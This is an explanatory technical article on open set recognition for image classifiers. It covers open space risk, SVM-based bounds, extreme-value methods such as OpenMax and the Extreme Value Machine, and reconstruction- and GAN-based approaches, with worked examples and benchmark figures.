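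The example shows how little the second plane does to the original ratio. A strip of width 2 that just encloses the data disc gives these values:

| Accepted region | Risk with a large disc of radius 10 | Risk with a large disc of radius 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| Strip of width 2 | 0.92 | 0.992 |
| Disc of radius 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The risk of the strip approaches 1 as the large disc grows, just as the risk of the half-plane does. Scheirer and colleagues nevertheless give the slab's risk as zero for a very large ball, because they divide the slab's volume by that of the whole ball. Their definition instead divides the accepted volume in open space by the total accepted volume. The strip and the half-plane do differ in how much of the large disc they cover. The strip covers 13% at radius 10 and 1.3% at radius 100, while the half-plane always covers 50%. But only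 the last region in the table has the same risk however large the ball is.

### Scores that fall to zero with distance

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) proposed a way to bound the accepted region in every direction. In its compact abating probability model, the probability that an input belongs to a class falls ("abates") as the input moves away from the known data and reaches zero beyond some limit.

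In a simple version, the probability falls linearly with distance to the nearest training example, from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 3, and stays at 0 beyond that. With a threshold of 2/3, the classifier accepts inputs up to a distance of 1. In the data disc example, it therefore accepts the disc of radius 2, with a risk of 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.9 shrinks the accepted disc to a radius of 1.3 and lowers the risk to 0.41.

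Thresholding bounds the risk because requiring a minimum probability is equivalent to setting a maximum distance from the nearest training example. The classifier then accepts only points inside a finite number of balls, one around each training example, so the accepted region has finite volume. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines open space as everything in the large ball that is more than a distance r from every positive training example. If the classifier accepts nothing beyond r, the accepted region contains no open space and the risk is zero.

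Bendale and Boult proved that this also works for weighted sums of such models, as long as no weight is negative. Designers can therefore combine several scores, each based on the distance to a different part of the training data. However, Bendale and Boult warn that when the threshold is set for zero risk, the classifier may generalise little or not at all to new examples.

A reject option doesn't by itself control open space risk. A linear SVM that rejects inputs close to its boundary still accepts the rest of the half-space, including points far from any training data. Softmax can undo the effect of distance even when every class's score falls with distance. It discards the overall level of the scores and keeps only the differences between them, so a distant input with low scores for every class can still get a high probability for one.

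Reducing the number of features can bring back the slab's weakness. If a system discards some features and measures distance using only the rest, two inputs that differ only in the discarded features get the same score, even if they are far apart in the original space. Bendale and Boult show that zero risk in the reduced space can carry over to the original space, but any nonzero risk may grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions.

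### When a curved boundary is bounded

An SVM can have a curved boundary if it replaces the products in its score with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The most common choice, the radial basis function kernel, is e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between the inputs and γ controls how quickly similarity fades. The score becomes

score(x) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ e^(−γdᵢ²) + b

where dᵢ is the distance from x to training example i, yᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and αᵢ is a weight set by training.

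A support vector machine with a radial kernel accepts a bounded region if and only if its bias b is negative, as Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues proved in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (2016). Every other term in the machine's sum fades with distance, so far from all the training examples the total approaches b. The machine therefore rejects distant inputs if b is negative and accepts them in every direction if b is positive. Scheirer and colleagues described radial kernels as having a bounded volume, but this holds only when b is negative.

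For example, if the score has a single positive term of weight 1 and γ is 1, a machine with a bias of −0.2 accepts inputs while e^(−d²) is above 0.2, which is up to a distance of about 1.27. With a bias of +0.2, it accepts inputs at any distance.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues checked the sign of the bias on 22 datasets. On average, the bias was negative in 98.5% of the machines when they trained each class against all the others, but in only 50.3% when they trained classes against each other in pairs. They explain informally that when a class is trained against all the others, the negative examples come from several classes and tend to surround the positive ones. In a pair, the two classes divide the whole space between them, so at least one must have an unbounded region.

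Even if 98.5% of classes are bounded, a single unbounded class is enough to label an infinite amount of space as known. If the signs of the biases were independent across classes, a system with 12 known classes would have about a one in six chance of containing at least one unbounded class. Mendes Júnior and colleagues therefore added the term λb to the quantity that training minimises, which pushes the bias b down, and discarded any settings that produced a bias of zero or more.

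Their method ranked first on most of their measures. Two methods based on extreme value statistics came close behind, and one of them, PISVM, does not guarantee a bounded region. Bounding the region therefore gave no clear advantage in these tests, perhaps because few test inputs fell in the distant regions that the guarantee covers.

### Unknown classes close to known ones

Open space risk is a ratio of volumes, but real inputs do not spread evenly through space. A zebra's features probably lie close to those of horses, well inside any reasonable distance limit. A classifier can have zero open space risk and still label every zebra a horse, because the risk counts only the accepted region far from the training data. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions could include how likely each class is and where its inputs tend to fall, but researchers would have to assume both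 for unknown classes.

Boult, who co-wrote the original definition, later helped show in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) that bounded risk is easy to achieve with deep networks. Inputs such as pixel values lie within a fixed range. If each operation in the network also has a bounded output, every feature vector must fall inside some finite box. A classifier that rejects everything outside the box then has bounded open space risk.

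However, no image can produce features outside that box, so the extra rule never rejects anything. A bounded risk can also still be large. The half-plane in the example covers a finite area once the features are confined to a disc of radius 10, but its risk is still 0.98. Jafarzadeh and colleagues assume bounded risk in their definitions. They suggest that overlap between the features of known and unknown classes is at least as serious a problem for deep networks as features far from the training data.

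### How far is far?

The definition also needs a distance at which open space begins. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) identifies defining open space, along with finding a computable version of the risk, as the main challenge in using the theory. The choice of distance can completely change the risk calculated for the same classifier. In the example, the classifier that accepts a disc of radius 2 has a risk of 0.75 if open space begins at the edge of the data, 0.44 if it begins half a unit farther out, and zero if it begins one unit out.

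Whether an input is far from the training data also depends on how distance is measured. Expressing one feature in grams instead of kilograms makes differences in it 1,000 times larger, so two inputs that were close together can become far apart. In a deep network, training sets the scale of the features to separate the known classes.

Volume is also a poor measure of risk when there are many features. If data filled a ball in 3,780 dimensions and a classifier accepted a ball only 1% wider, more than 99.99% of the accepted volume would lie outside the data. Real data do not fill such a ball, but the calculation shows why a figure like the risk of 0.75 in two dimensions would not be useful in thousands of dimensions.

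The 1-vs-set machine leaves part of this decision to the user, who sets the pressures on its two planes. The training data can at least provide a scale, since they show how far apart members of a class usually lie. Scheirer, Jain and Boult used the most extreme training scores for this purpose in their Weibull-calibrated SVM.

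## Can the statistics of extreme values tell when an input is too far from a class?

Whether a classifier should reject a photograph that lies far from the average horse depends on how far from that average photographs of real horses can lie. The largest distances in the training data are more informative about this than the average distance, because two classes can have the same average distance even though one has no members beyond twice that average and the other has several at five times it. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that describes how such extreme values behave.

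### Why extreme values follow a pattern

According to the central limit theorem, the sum or average of many independent measurements roughly follows a bell curve, for almost any distribution of the individual measurements. The Fisher–Tippett theorem is the counterpart for the largest value in a sample. Suppose you draw n independent values from one distribution, record the largest, and repeat this many times. If the recorded maxima, suitably shifted and rescaled, settle into a fixed distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull.

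Only the reversed Weibull has an upper limit, so it is the usual choice for the maximum of a bounded quantity. Flipping the sign of every value turns maxima into minima and gives the ordinary Weibull distribution, which has a lower limit. It suits the smallest of a set of distances, since a distance cannot be negative. The probability that a Weibull value is at most x is

F(x) = 1 − e^(−((x − τ) ÷ λ)^κ)

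when x is above τ, and zero otherwise. The lower limit is τ, λ sets the scale, and κ sets the shape.

For example, the smallest of 100 numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.01 only if all 100 do, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. The Weibull distribution with τ = 0, λ = 0.01 and κ = 1 gives e⁻¹, or about 0.368.

To use this for rejection, researchers fit a Weibull distribution to the most extreme distances or scores in a class's training data. For a new input at distance d, the fitted cumulative distribution F(d) estimates the fraction of the class's outliers that would be closer than d. A value near 1 means that a member of the class would hardly ever be so far away. The fit ignores typical members, so it requires no assumption about how they are distributed.

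### First uses with support vector machines

The Weibull-calibrated SVM of Scheirer, Jain and Boult applies this idea to the scores of an SVM with a curved boundary. It fits one distribution to the scores of the class's own examples near the boundary and another to those of the other classes. A second SVM, trained only on the class's own examples, provides the compact abating probability by rejecting distant inputs. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) describes the method as more accurate than the earlier linear one but as needing more computation and storage.

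*Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (Jain, Scheirer and Boult, 2014) introduced the PI-SVM, which uses only the class's own scores. The method trains one SVM per class, collects the positive scores of that class's training examples, and fits a Weibull distribution to the smallest of them. The probability of inclusion is F(score), which is near 0 for a score barely above zero and near 1 for a score typical of the class. The system chooses the class with the highest probability, or rejects the input if that probability is too low.

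Jain and colleagues left the other classes' scores out of the PI-SVM's probability estimate for a class because an animal that is unlikely to be a cat or a dog is not necessarily a horse. The usual way to convert SVM scores into probabilities assumes that every input belongs either to the class or to one of its known alternatives. The PI-SVM still doesn't guarantee that the region of inputs it accepts is bounded, because its probability never falls as the SVM's score rises.

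### OpenMax, step by step

Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, brought extreme value theory to deep networks with OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that includes an "unknown" class. It works on a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way, and it uses the network's full list of logits, which they call the activation vector. The preparation has three steps:

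1. Run each class's training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly. For one ImageNet class, Bendale and Boult kept 1,224 of 1,300.
2. Average the logits of these images, entry by entry, to get the class's mean activation vector.
3. Measure how far each of these images lies from the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.

For a new input, OpenMax then does the following:

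1. Rank the classes by logit, and take the top α classes.
2. For each of these, measure the distance d from the input's logits to the class's mean activation vector, and multiply the class's logit by a weight. For the class ranked i, the weight is 1 − ((α − i) ÷ α) × F(d).
3. Add up the amounts removed from the logits and use the total as the logit of the "unknown" class.
4. Apply softmax to the known classes and the "unknown" class together.
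5. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The weight formula printed in the original OpenMax paper has 1 − F(d) where it should have F(d). As printed, the weight would rise with distance, so OpenMax would penalise the most typical horses. The paper's text refers to F instead, and *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) also defines a weight that falls as F rises.

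Suppose the animal classifier uses α = 3, and the mean activation vector for horses is 9 for "horse", 6 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", since horses share fur and four legs with the other two. The Weibull distribution for horses has τ = 6, λ = 3 and κ = 2. The zebra's logits are 3, 0 and 0, each 6 below the mean, so its distance is √(36 + 36 + 36), or about 10.4. F(10.4) is 0.88. "Horse" ranks first, so its weight is 1 − (2/3) × 0.88 = 0.41, and its logit falls from 3 to 1.23. The "unknown" class gets the remaining 1.77. The logits for "cat" and "dog" are zero, so their weights have no effect.

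| Class | Logit | Softmax | Revised logit | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.30 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Unknown | – | – | 1.77 | 0.52 |

OpenMax therefore rejects the zebra. A horse with logits of 9, 6 and 6 lies at the mean, so it keeps its full logit for "horse" and has a probability of at least 0.91. Softmax gives both inputs a probability of 0.91 for "horse", although only the zebra is far from the mean.

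OpenMax also limits how far an input can be from the horse mean and still be labeled "horse". If every number in the zebra's feature vector were ten times as large, its logits would be 30, 0 and 0, and softmax would give "horse" a probability of almost 1. The distance to the mean would be 22.6, so F would be almost exactly 1. "Horse" would keep a logit of 10 and "unknown" would get 20. This limit is loose, however. With features only three times as large, the logits are 9, 0 and 0. These are closer to the mean than the original zebra's logits were, and OpenMax accepts the input as a horse with a probability of 0.95.

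### The test on ImageNet

Bendale and Boult applied OpenMax to AlexNet, an early deep network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their test set contained 50,000 images from the known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that were in the 2010 version of the dataset but not the 2012 version, and 15,000 "fooling images". A fooling image looks like a meaningless pattern to people, but an algorithm has adjusted it until a network labels it with near certainty.

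OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-set machine trained on AlexNet's logits. Thresholded softmax was a stronger baseline, but with each method at its best threshold, OpenMax still handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly, a gain of about 4.3 percentage points. Its gain over AlexNet without rejection was 12.3 points.

The fooling images probably account for much of the gain. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is much better at rejecting them than at rejecting real photographs of unknown classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces high logits for other sharks and large fish as well as for "hammerhead". The algorithm that makes a fooling image raises the logit of one class without reproducing this pattern, so the image lies far from the class's mean. For one such image, OpenMax lowered the probability of "hammerhead" from softmax's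 0.98 to 0.00. For a photograph of an unknown fish that softmax labelled "hammerhead", it lowered the probability only from 0.25 to 0.10.

When Bendale and Boult used more than 20 distances for the Weibull fit, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images, but also so many known ones that the F-measure fell. Revising the logits of the top ten classes worked best, and revising more made almost no difference because lower-ranked classes have small logits. Bendale and Boult suggest using some images from outside the known classes to choose these settings, so OpenMax does make some assumptions about what unknown inputs look like.

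### What OpenMax cannot reject

OpenMax usually fails to reject unknown classes that are variants of known ones. For example, softmax and OpenMax both labelled a photograph of a subway train, an unknown class, as "streetcar", and OpenMax raised the probability of that label from 0.52 to 0.64. OpenMax can also reject images of known classes. Softmax correctly identified a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a probability of 0.9991, but OpenMax rejected the image as unknown.

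Bendale and Boult proved that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk. The proof relies on F(d) rising with the distance between lists of logits, and it does not cover which images the network maps to those logits. If a different zebra had logits of 8, 5 and 5, its distance to the horse mean would be 1.7, well below the 6 at which the Weibull distribution begins. F would then be zero, so OpenMax would leave the "horse" logit unchanged and accept the zebra as a horse as confidently as softmax does.

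The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. Bendale and Boult mainly used a combination of straight-line distance and cosine distance, which measures only the angle between two lists of numbers. They warn in their supplement that cosine distance alone may not restrict open space, because an input can be very far from the mean and still lie in nearly the same direction.

### The Extreme Value Machine

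OpenMax judges a distance by how spread out a class is. The Extreme Value Machine, introduced by Rudd and colleagues, judges it by how close the other known classes are. For each training example, it finds the nearest examples from other classes and halves their distances, since the midpoint between two examples is a natural place to divide their classes. It then fits a Weibull distribution with τ = 0 to the smallest half-distances. The probability that a new input at distance d belongs with the training example is

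probability of inclusion = e^(−(d ÷ λ)^κ)

which is 1 − F(d). A class's probability is the highest that any of its training examples gives, and the system rejects the input if no class reaches the threshold.

Suppose the half-distances from one horse photograph to the nearest cats and dogs give λ = 5 and κ = 4. The probability of inclusion is then 0.94 for an input at distance 2.5 from the photograph, 0.37 at distance 5, and less than 0.01 at distance 7.5. Each training example has its own λ and κ, so the accepted region can be narrower where classes are close together.

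Storing a model for every training example would take a lot of memory and slow down classification, so the Extreme Value Machine removes redundant models. If one horse's model gives a second horse a high enough probability of inclusion, the second horse's model is redundant. The method looks for the smallest set of examples that covers all the others in the class, and keeps only these "extreme vectors". Keeping fewer examples also makes it easier to update the classifier when new classes arrive, which the method was mainly designed to do.

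### The objection to using distances between known classes

The width of the accepted region depends on which other classes are known. If the horse classifier's other classes were trucks and ships, twice as far away, λ would be about 10, and the same input at distance 7.5 would have a probability of inclusion of 0.73. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, consider this the method's most important weakness. A known class far from the others gets a large region, and an unknown class nearby can fall inside it. In their view, the distances between known classes do not indicate where unknown ones will appear.

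They also object to how the method applies the theory. Setting τ to zero assumes that two classes can come arbitrarily close together, but well-separated classes always have a gap between them. The Fisher–Tippett theorem describes the single most extreme value in each of many samples, while the several most extreme values of one sample have a different limiting distribution, the generalized Pareto. The second objection also applies to OpenMax, which fits its Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances in a single sample.

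Vignotto and Engelke proposed two replacements that treat all known classes as one group and only decide whether to accept an input. The simpler one is the GEV classifier, named after the generalized extreme value distribution, which covers all three families. It measures the distance from each training example to its nearest neighbour and fits a reversed Weibull distribution to the negatives of these distances. It rejects a new input if its nearest neighbour is improbably far away. The user can set the cut-off to wrongly reject a chosen share of known inputs, such as about 5%, whereas the Extreme Value Machine's threshold has no such interpretation.

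The GPD classifier, named after the generalized Pareto distribution, compares the distances from an input to its nearest training examples. Inside a two-dimensional cloud of data, the number of examples within a distance r grows roughly with r², so the closest of 20 neighbours is usually much closer than the 20th. Outside the cloud, all 20 may be at nearly the same distance. The classifier divides each distance by the largest, takes logarithms and averages the results. With p features, the average approaches −1/p (−0.5 in two dimensions) for an input inside the data and 0 for one outside. If an input passes this test, a second test still rejects it when the training data around it are too sparse.

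Vignotto and Engelke compared the methods on an artificial two-dimensional problem with three known classes and one unknown class. The unknown class was clearly separate from the known classes, but it was closer to one of them than the other two were. The Extreme Value Machine had an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.997 for the GPD classifier and 0.999 for the GEV classifier. They built the example to expose this weakness, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

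On a dataset of letters described by 16 features, with 15 letters known, the GPD classifier did best and the other two were close. On medical records with 21 features, where healthy people were the known class and thyroid patients the unknown one, the AUROC was 0.931 for the GPD classifier, 0.912 for a one-class SVM and 0.897 for the GEV classifier. The Extreme Value Machine could not be tested on these records because it needs at least two known classes.

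These feature counts are small compared with the hundreds or thousands in a deep network. With 2,000 features, the GPD classifier's average would be −0.0005 for an input inside the data, which would make such an input hard to distinguish from one outside. Vignotto and Engelke left tests on deep image features for later work.

### The large-scale comparison

Bisgin and colleagues also tested OpenMax and the Extreme Value Machine on their three divisions of ImageNet, using ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet. In the easiest division, the known classes were dog breeds and the unknown classes were devices, vehicles and food. In the second, the unknown classes were other four-legged animals. In the third, known and unknown classes came from the same broad groups. The table gives the percentage of known images that each method accepted and labelled correctly when the network trained only on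 known classes.

| Unknown classes | Unknown images accepted | Softmax probability | Highest logit | OpenMax | Extreme Value Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, vehicles, food | 1 in 100 | 32 | 50 | 55 | 31 |
| Devices, vehicles, food | 1 in 10 | 55 | 66 | 62 | 59 |
| Other four-legged animals | 1 in 100 | 19 | 28 | 17 | 19 |
| Other four-legged animals | 1 in 10 | 44 | 50 | 42 | 45 |
| Same groups as the known classes | 1 in 10 | 54 | 52 | 55 | 52 |

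OpenMax did much better than softmax when the unknown classes were very different from dogs and the user tolerated few false acceptances. Its lead was even larger when one unknown image in 1,000 was accepted, with OpenMax scoring 28%, the highest logit 14% and softmax 8%. OpenMax was slightly worse than softmax when the unknown classes were other four-legged animals, and the two were almost equal in the third division. The highest logit, which needs no fitting, beat OpenMax in three of the five rows.

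The Extreme Value Machine had no consistent advantage over softmax. Bisgin and colleagues attribute this to its use of distances between classes, much as Vignotto and Engelke had predicted. Bisgin's team had also tuned its settings on background classes, and those settings did not suit different unknown classes. It did especially poorly on a network trained to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given background images. On that network, with devices, vehicles and food as the unknown classes and one unknown image in 100 accepted, the Extreme Value Machine correctly labelled 3% of known images, softmax 41% and OpenMax 59%.

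OpenMax worked best when it was fitted to many more distances than just the extremes. Bisgin and colleagues tried fitting the Weibull distribution to between 10 and 1,000 distances per class, and the best choices ranged from 250 to 1,000. ImageNet has only about 1,000 to 1,300 training images per class, so many of these fits covered most of a class. Extreme value theory gives no reason to expect that much of a class to follow a Weibull distribution, although the curve may still fit well enough to be useful.

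They also had to multiply the training distances by 1.5 to 2.3 before fitting. They suspect this was necessary because the network had trained on the same images. Training pulls those images close to their class mean, and new photographs of the same class tend to land farther out. Even a perfect model of the largest training distances would then reject too many genuine horses. Their version of OpenMax also used cosine distance on the feature vectors, so the original proof that OpenMax limits open space risk does not apply to it.

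Fitting a better distribution cannot help when the network gives known and unknown inputs the same features, and ordinary training does little to prevent this. Yoshihashi and colleagues therefore trained their network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, to preserve details that classification alone can discard. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) instead added artificial images of unknown classes to the training data.

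## Can a model spot the unknown by trying to reconstruct or imagine it?

A classifier trained without zebras may discard the stripes that could reveal a zebra as unknown. Generative networks, which produce images or features instead of labels, can help in two ways. In reconstruction, a network learns to rebuild images of the known classes, and the system rejects any input the network rebuilds badly. In generation, a network makes stand-ins for unknown classes, and the classifier trains on them as examples of what to reject.

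### Rejecting what a network cannot rebuild

Reconstruction usually relies on an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from that list. The reconstruction error measures how far the result is from the original, for instance by adding up the absolute differences between their pixels. An autoencoder trained only on cats, dogs and horses should learn ways of compressing images that work for those animals but not for others.

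*C2AE* (class conditioned auto-encoder), by Oza and Patel, applies this idea to an ordinary classifier. They first train an encoder and a classification layer to label the known classes. Then they freeze the encoder, so that later training can't reduce classification accuracy, and train a decoder to rebuild images from the encoder's features.

The decoder also receives a class label, written as a list with +1 for the chosen class and −1 for all the others. For "horse", in the order cat, dog, horse, the list is −1, −1, +1. Two small networks turn this list into a set of multipliers, γ, and a set of offsets, β. Instead of the feature vector z, the decoder gets

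γ × z + β

calculated entry by entry. The same horse photograph therefore gives the decoder different inputs under the labels "horse" and "cat".

Given a photograph of a horse and the label "horse", the decoder learns to reproduce the photograph. If the label is wrong, it learns to produce a training image that does not show a horse. Matched pairs have a weight of 0.9 in the training loss and mismatched pairs 0.1. A zebra, which is not one of the training classes, matches no label, so ideally the decoder reconstructs it badly under all of them.

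At test time, the system runs the decoder once for each known class and keeps the smallest reconstruction error. If that error is below a threshold, the system outputs the classifier's label. Otherwise it rejects the input. With 1,000 known classes, it would need 1,000 decoder runs per image, and Oza and Patel acknowledge the extra time as a drawback.

### A threshold from two sets of errors

C2AE needs no unknown images to set its threshold. Every training image provides one error under its correct label and another under a randomly chosen wrong label. The matched errors stand in for known inputs and the mismatched errors for unknown ones. The method fits generalized Pareto distributions to the tails where the two sets overlap, then looks for the threshold τ that minimises

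(1 − p) × (share of matched errors above τ) + p × (share of mismatched errors below τ)

where p is the expected share of unknown inputs. Suppose a threshold of 0.30 would reject 4% of the matched cases and accept 10% of the mismatched ones, while 0.35 would reject 1% and accept 16%. If half of all inputs are unknown, the expected error rates are 7% and 8.5%, so 0.30 is better. If only a tenth are unknown, they are 4.6% and 2.5%, and 0.35 is better. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes an earlier method that also modelled the tails of matched and mismatched errors, but used sparse representations instead of a deep decoder.

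In images of house numbers, Oza and Patel found that the reconstruction errors for real unknown digits were distributed much like the mismatched errors from training. This may not hold with many known classes, because each mismatched error comes from one wrong label, while an unknown input is scored by its smallest error across all the known labels. If 1% of mismatched errors fell below the threshold and errors under different labels were independent, an unknown input would be accepted as known about 6% of the time with six known classes and 18% with 20.

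C2AE's AUROC was 0.895 on CIFAR-10 and 0.748 on TinyImageNet, compared with 0.677 and 0.577 for softmax probability. In a test on photographs of faces, with 12 people known and up to 5,705 unknown, Oza and Patel added the method's parts one at a time. The accuracy of a decoder trained only on matched labels fell quickly as the number of unknown people grew, while the accuracy of one also trained on mismatched labels declined much less. The two versions also set their thresholds differently, so the mismatched training may not account for the whole difference.

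C2AE's advantage over softmax disappeared in a later test. *OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) treated all 200 TinyImageNet classes as known and used four other datasets as the unknown inputs. C2AE had an average AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.754 for softmax probability.

### Using reconstruction to get better features

CROSR, the method of Yoshihashi and colleagues, uses reconstruction only during training, so reconstruction error plays no part in rejection. The network takes a short summary, usually of 32 numbers, from each of several stages, and a decoder learns to rebuild the image with the help of these summaries. At test time, the system joins the summaries to the logits, measures how far the combined list lies from each class's mean, and applies OpenMax to the distances. A zebra's stripes may show up in a summary from an early stage even if they have no effect on its logits.

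The researchers trained networks on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used cropped ImageNet photographs as the unknown inputs. The table gives the F-measure with "unknown" counted as a class.

| Network | OpenMax after ordinary training | OpenMax after training that includes reconstruction | CROSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.721 |
| DenseNet, a stronger network | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.733 |

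The whole gain with the plain network came from adding the summaries to the distance, while nearly all of the gain with DenseNet came from the change in training. CROSR also beat OpenMax on text, with an F-measure of 0.582 against 0.532 on Wikipedia articles from four known and ten unknown topics. But it was worse than OpenMax at rejecting pure random noise with a network trained on digits (0.826 against 0.890), and hardly better on the standard splits of SVHN, with an AUROC of 0.899 against 0.894.

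Sun, Yang and colleagues (2020) object in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* that C2AE's results depend heavily on which images it uses for the mismatched pairs. Their alternative, CGDL, is based on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of possible codes for each image rather than a single code. An ordinary variational autoencoder pulls all these distributions towards one central Gaussian, which mixes the classes together. CGDL gives each known class its own Gaussian and learns where to centre it. The training loss combines the reconstruction error, a penalty when an image's distribution differs from its class's Gaussian, and a heavily weighted classification loss.

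CGDL rejects an input if its code is improbable under every class's Gaussian, or if its reconstruction error is higher than that of 95% of the training images. It had a higher F-measure than softmax on all five benchmarks tested, including MNIST (0.837 against 0.768) and CIFAR-10 (0.655 against 0.600). CROSR did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with 0.668. On the cropped ImageNet photographs, CGDL scored 0.840 and C2AE 0.837, while CROSR with the plain network scored 0.721.

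To test whether a code is improbable for a class, CGDL first computes, for each of the code's 32 dimensions, the share of the class that lies closer to the mean than the input does. It then multiplies the 32 shares together, subtracts the product from 1, and counts the code as improbable only if the result is below 0.5. If an input is exactly at the mean in one dimension, the product is zero and the result is 1, so the input passes no matter how far it is from the mean in the other 31. The region this test accepts is therefore unbounded, like the slab of the 1-vs-set machine.

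### When the decoder rebuilds the wrong things well

An autoencoder that has learned edges, colours and textures can use them to rebuild images of many classes it never trained on. Zebras are shaped much like horses, and a plain image is easy to rebuild whatever it shows. Pixel error also weights background pixels the same as all others.

Suppose the animal fills 20% of a picture. For a horse in front of dense leaves, the average error might be 0.05 on the animal and 0.15 on the leaves, or 0.13 overall. For a zebra on bare sand, it might be 0.20 on the animal and 0.02 on the sand, or about 0.06 overall. A threshold on the overall error would reject the horse before the zebra, even though the decoder rebuilt the horse much better.

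Sun and colleagues tested seven versions of their system on CIFAR-100, with 15 known classes and between 15 and 85 unknown ones. The version that rejected images by reconstruction error alone did worst, even worse than an ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold. Adding reconstruction error to the Gaussian test improved the results only slightly. Each version had a single fixed threshold, so a poor choice of threshold may explain part of the difference.

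Kong and Ramanan tested BiGANs, generative networks that can both rebuild an image and score how realistic it is. The realism score comes from the discriminator, which learns to tell real training examples from generated ones. The researchers trained one BiGAN on pixels and another on a classifier's feature vectors, then compared the reconstruction and realism scores by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

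| Dataset | Reconstruction error, pixels | Reconstruction error, features | Discriminator, pixels | Discriminator, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.822 | 0.976 | 0.880 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.973 |

Switching from pixels to features helped most on the house numbers, where colour, blur and neighbouring digits vary widely within each class. Even on features, the discriminator did slightly better than the reconstruction error. The figures in all four columns are probably optimistic, because the researchers used images of unknown classes to choose among versions of each network.

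Sun and Dong describe a method by Huang and colleagues that trains a separate autoencoder for each known class to rebuild the classifier's feature maps, and uses the reconstruction errors in place of logits. Compared with pixels, features leave out most of the irrelevant background, but they may also leave out the zebra's stripes.

Class conditioning can also deal with irrelevant detail. *Counterfactual Zero-Shot and Open-Set Visual Recognition* (2021) separates an image's class from its other attributes, then generates a version of the image for each known class while keeping those attributes. For a house number, these include the colours of the digit and the background. Differences between the input and the generated images should then mostly reflect class. The method had a higher F-measure than earlier methods on every dataset tested, though according to the paper, results vary widely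 across the usual five random splits.

Masking hides part of the image before reconstruction, so the decoder can't just copy the detail. If part of a zebra's flank is hidden, a decoder trained on horses might fill it with plain brown, and the difference from the real stripes would show that the animal is unknown. However, if other stripes are visible, the decoder may be able to continue them.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also rebuild an input. The system adds noise to the picture, has a model trained on known classes remove it, and compares the result with the original. With too little noise, a zebra from an unknown class keeps its stripes, and with too much, even a horse from a known class may come back as a different horse. *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) lists diffusion among the generative methods for open-set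 recognition, but the two works it cites are from the related fields of novelty detection and out-of-distribution detection.

### Measuring density instead of error

A model can also estimate how common an input is among the training data, without reconstructing it. A flow-based model does this with an invertible network that maps the data onto a simple bell curve, so it can calculate an exact probability density for each input. When applied to pixels, it has a similar weakness to reconstruction. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which a flow trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to house numbers. The paper's own system, OpenHybrid, fits the flow to a classifier's features and trains both together. It rejects any input whose density is below a threshold, set at the lowest density in the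 training set plus an adjustable margin. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of the earlier problem in their tests. Like OpenMax, though, OpenHybrid cannot reject a zebra whose features match those of a typical horse.

### Making stand-ins for unknown classes

An "other" class is limited by the examples engineers can collect, but they can also generate more, usually with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until the generated images look realistic.

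*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* introduced G-OpenMax, which uses a GAN that takes a class as part of its input. G-OpenMax creates a new class by mixing known ones, for example 0.6 horse, 0.3 cat and 0.1 dog. It then runs an ordinary classifier on each generated image and keeps the image only if the predicted class differs from the one with the largest weight in the mix. A new classifier is trained on the known classes plus these images as an "unknown" class, and OpenMax adjusts that classifier's outputs.

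A GAN trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced some images that looked like 8s and 9s. G-OpenMax detected up to about 10 percentage points more of the unknown handwritten characters than OpenMax. It did not obviously improve results on ImageNet photographs, because the mixtures either had unrealistic colours and shapes or looked like a single known class. The selection rule may also accept bad examples, such as a mixture of horse and cat that looks exactly like a cat. Researchers still adapt the method for data where good mixtures seem easier to make. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) proposes a version for identifying drones by their radio signals.

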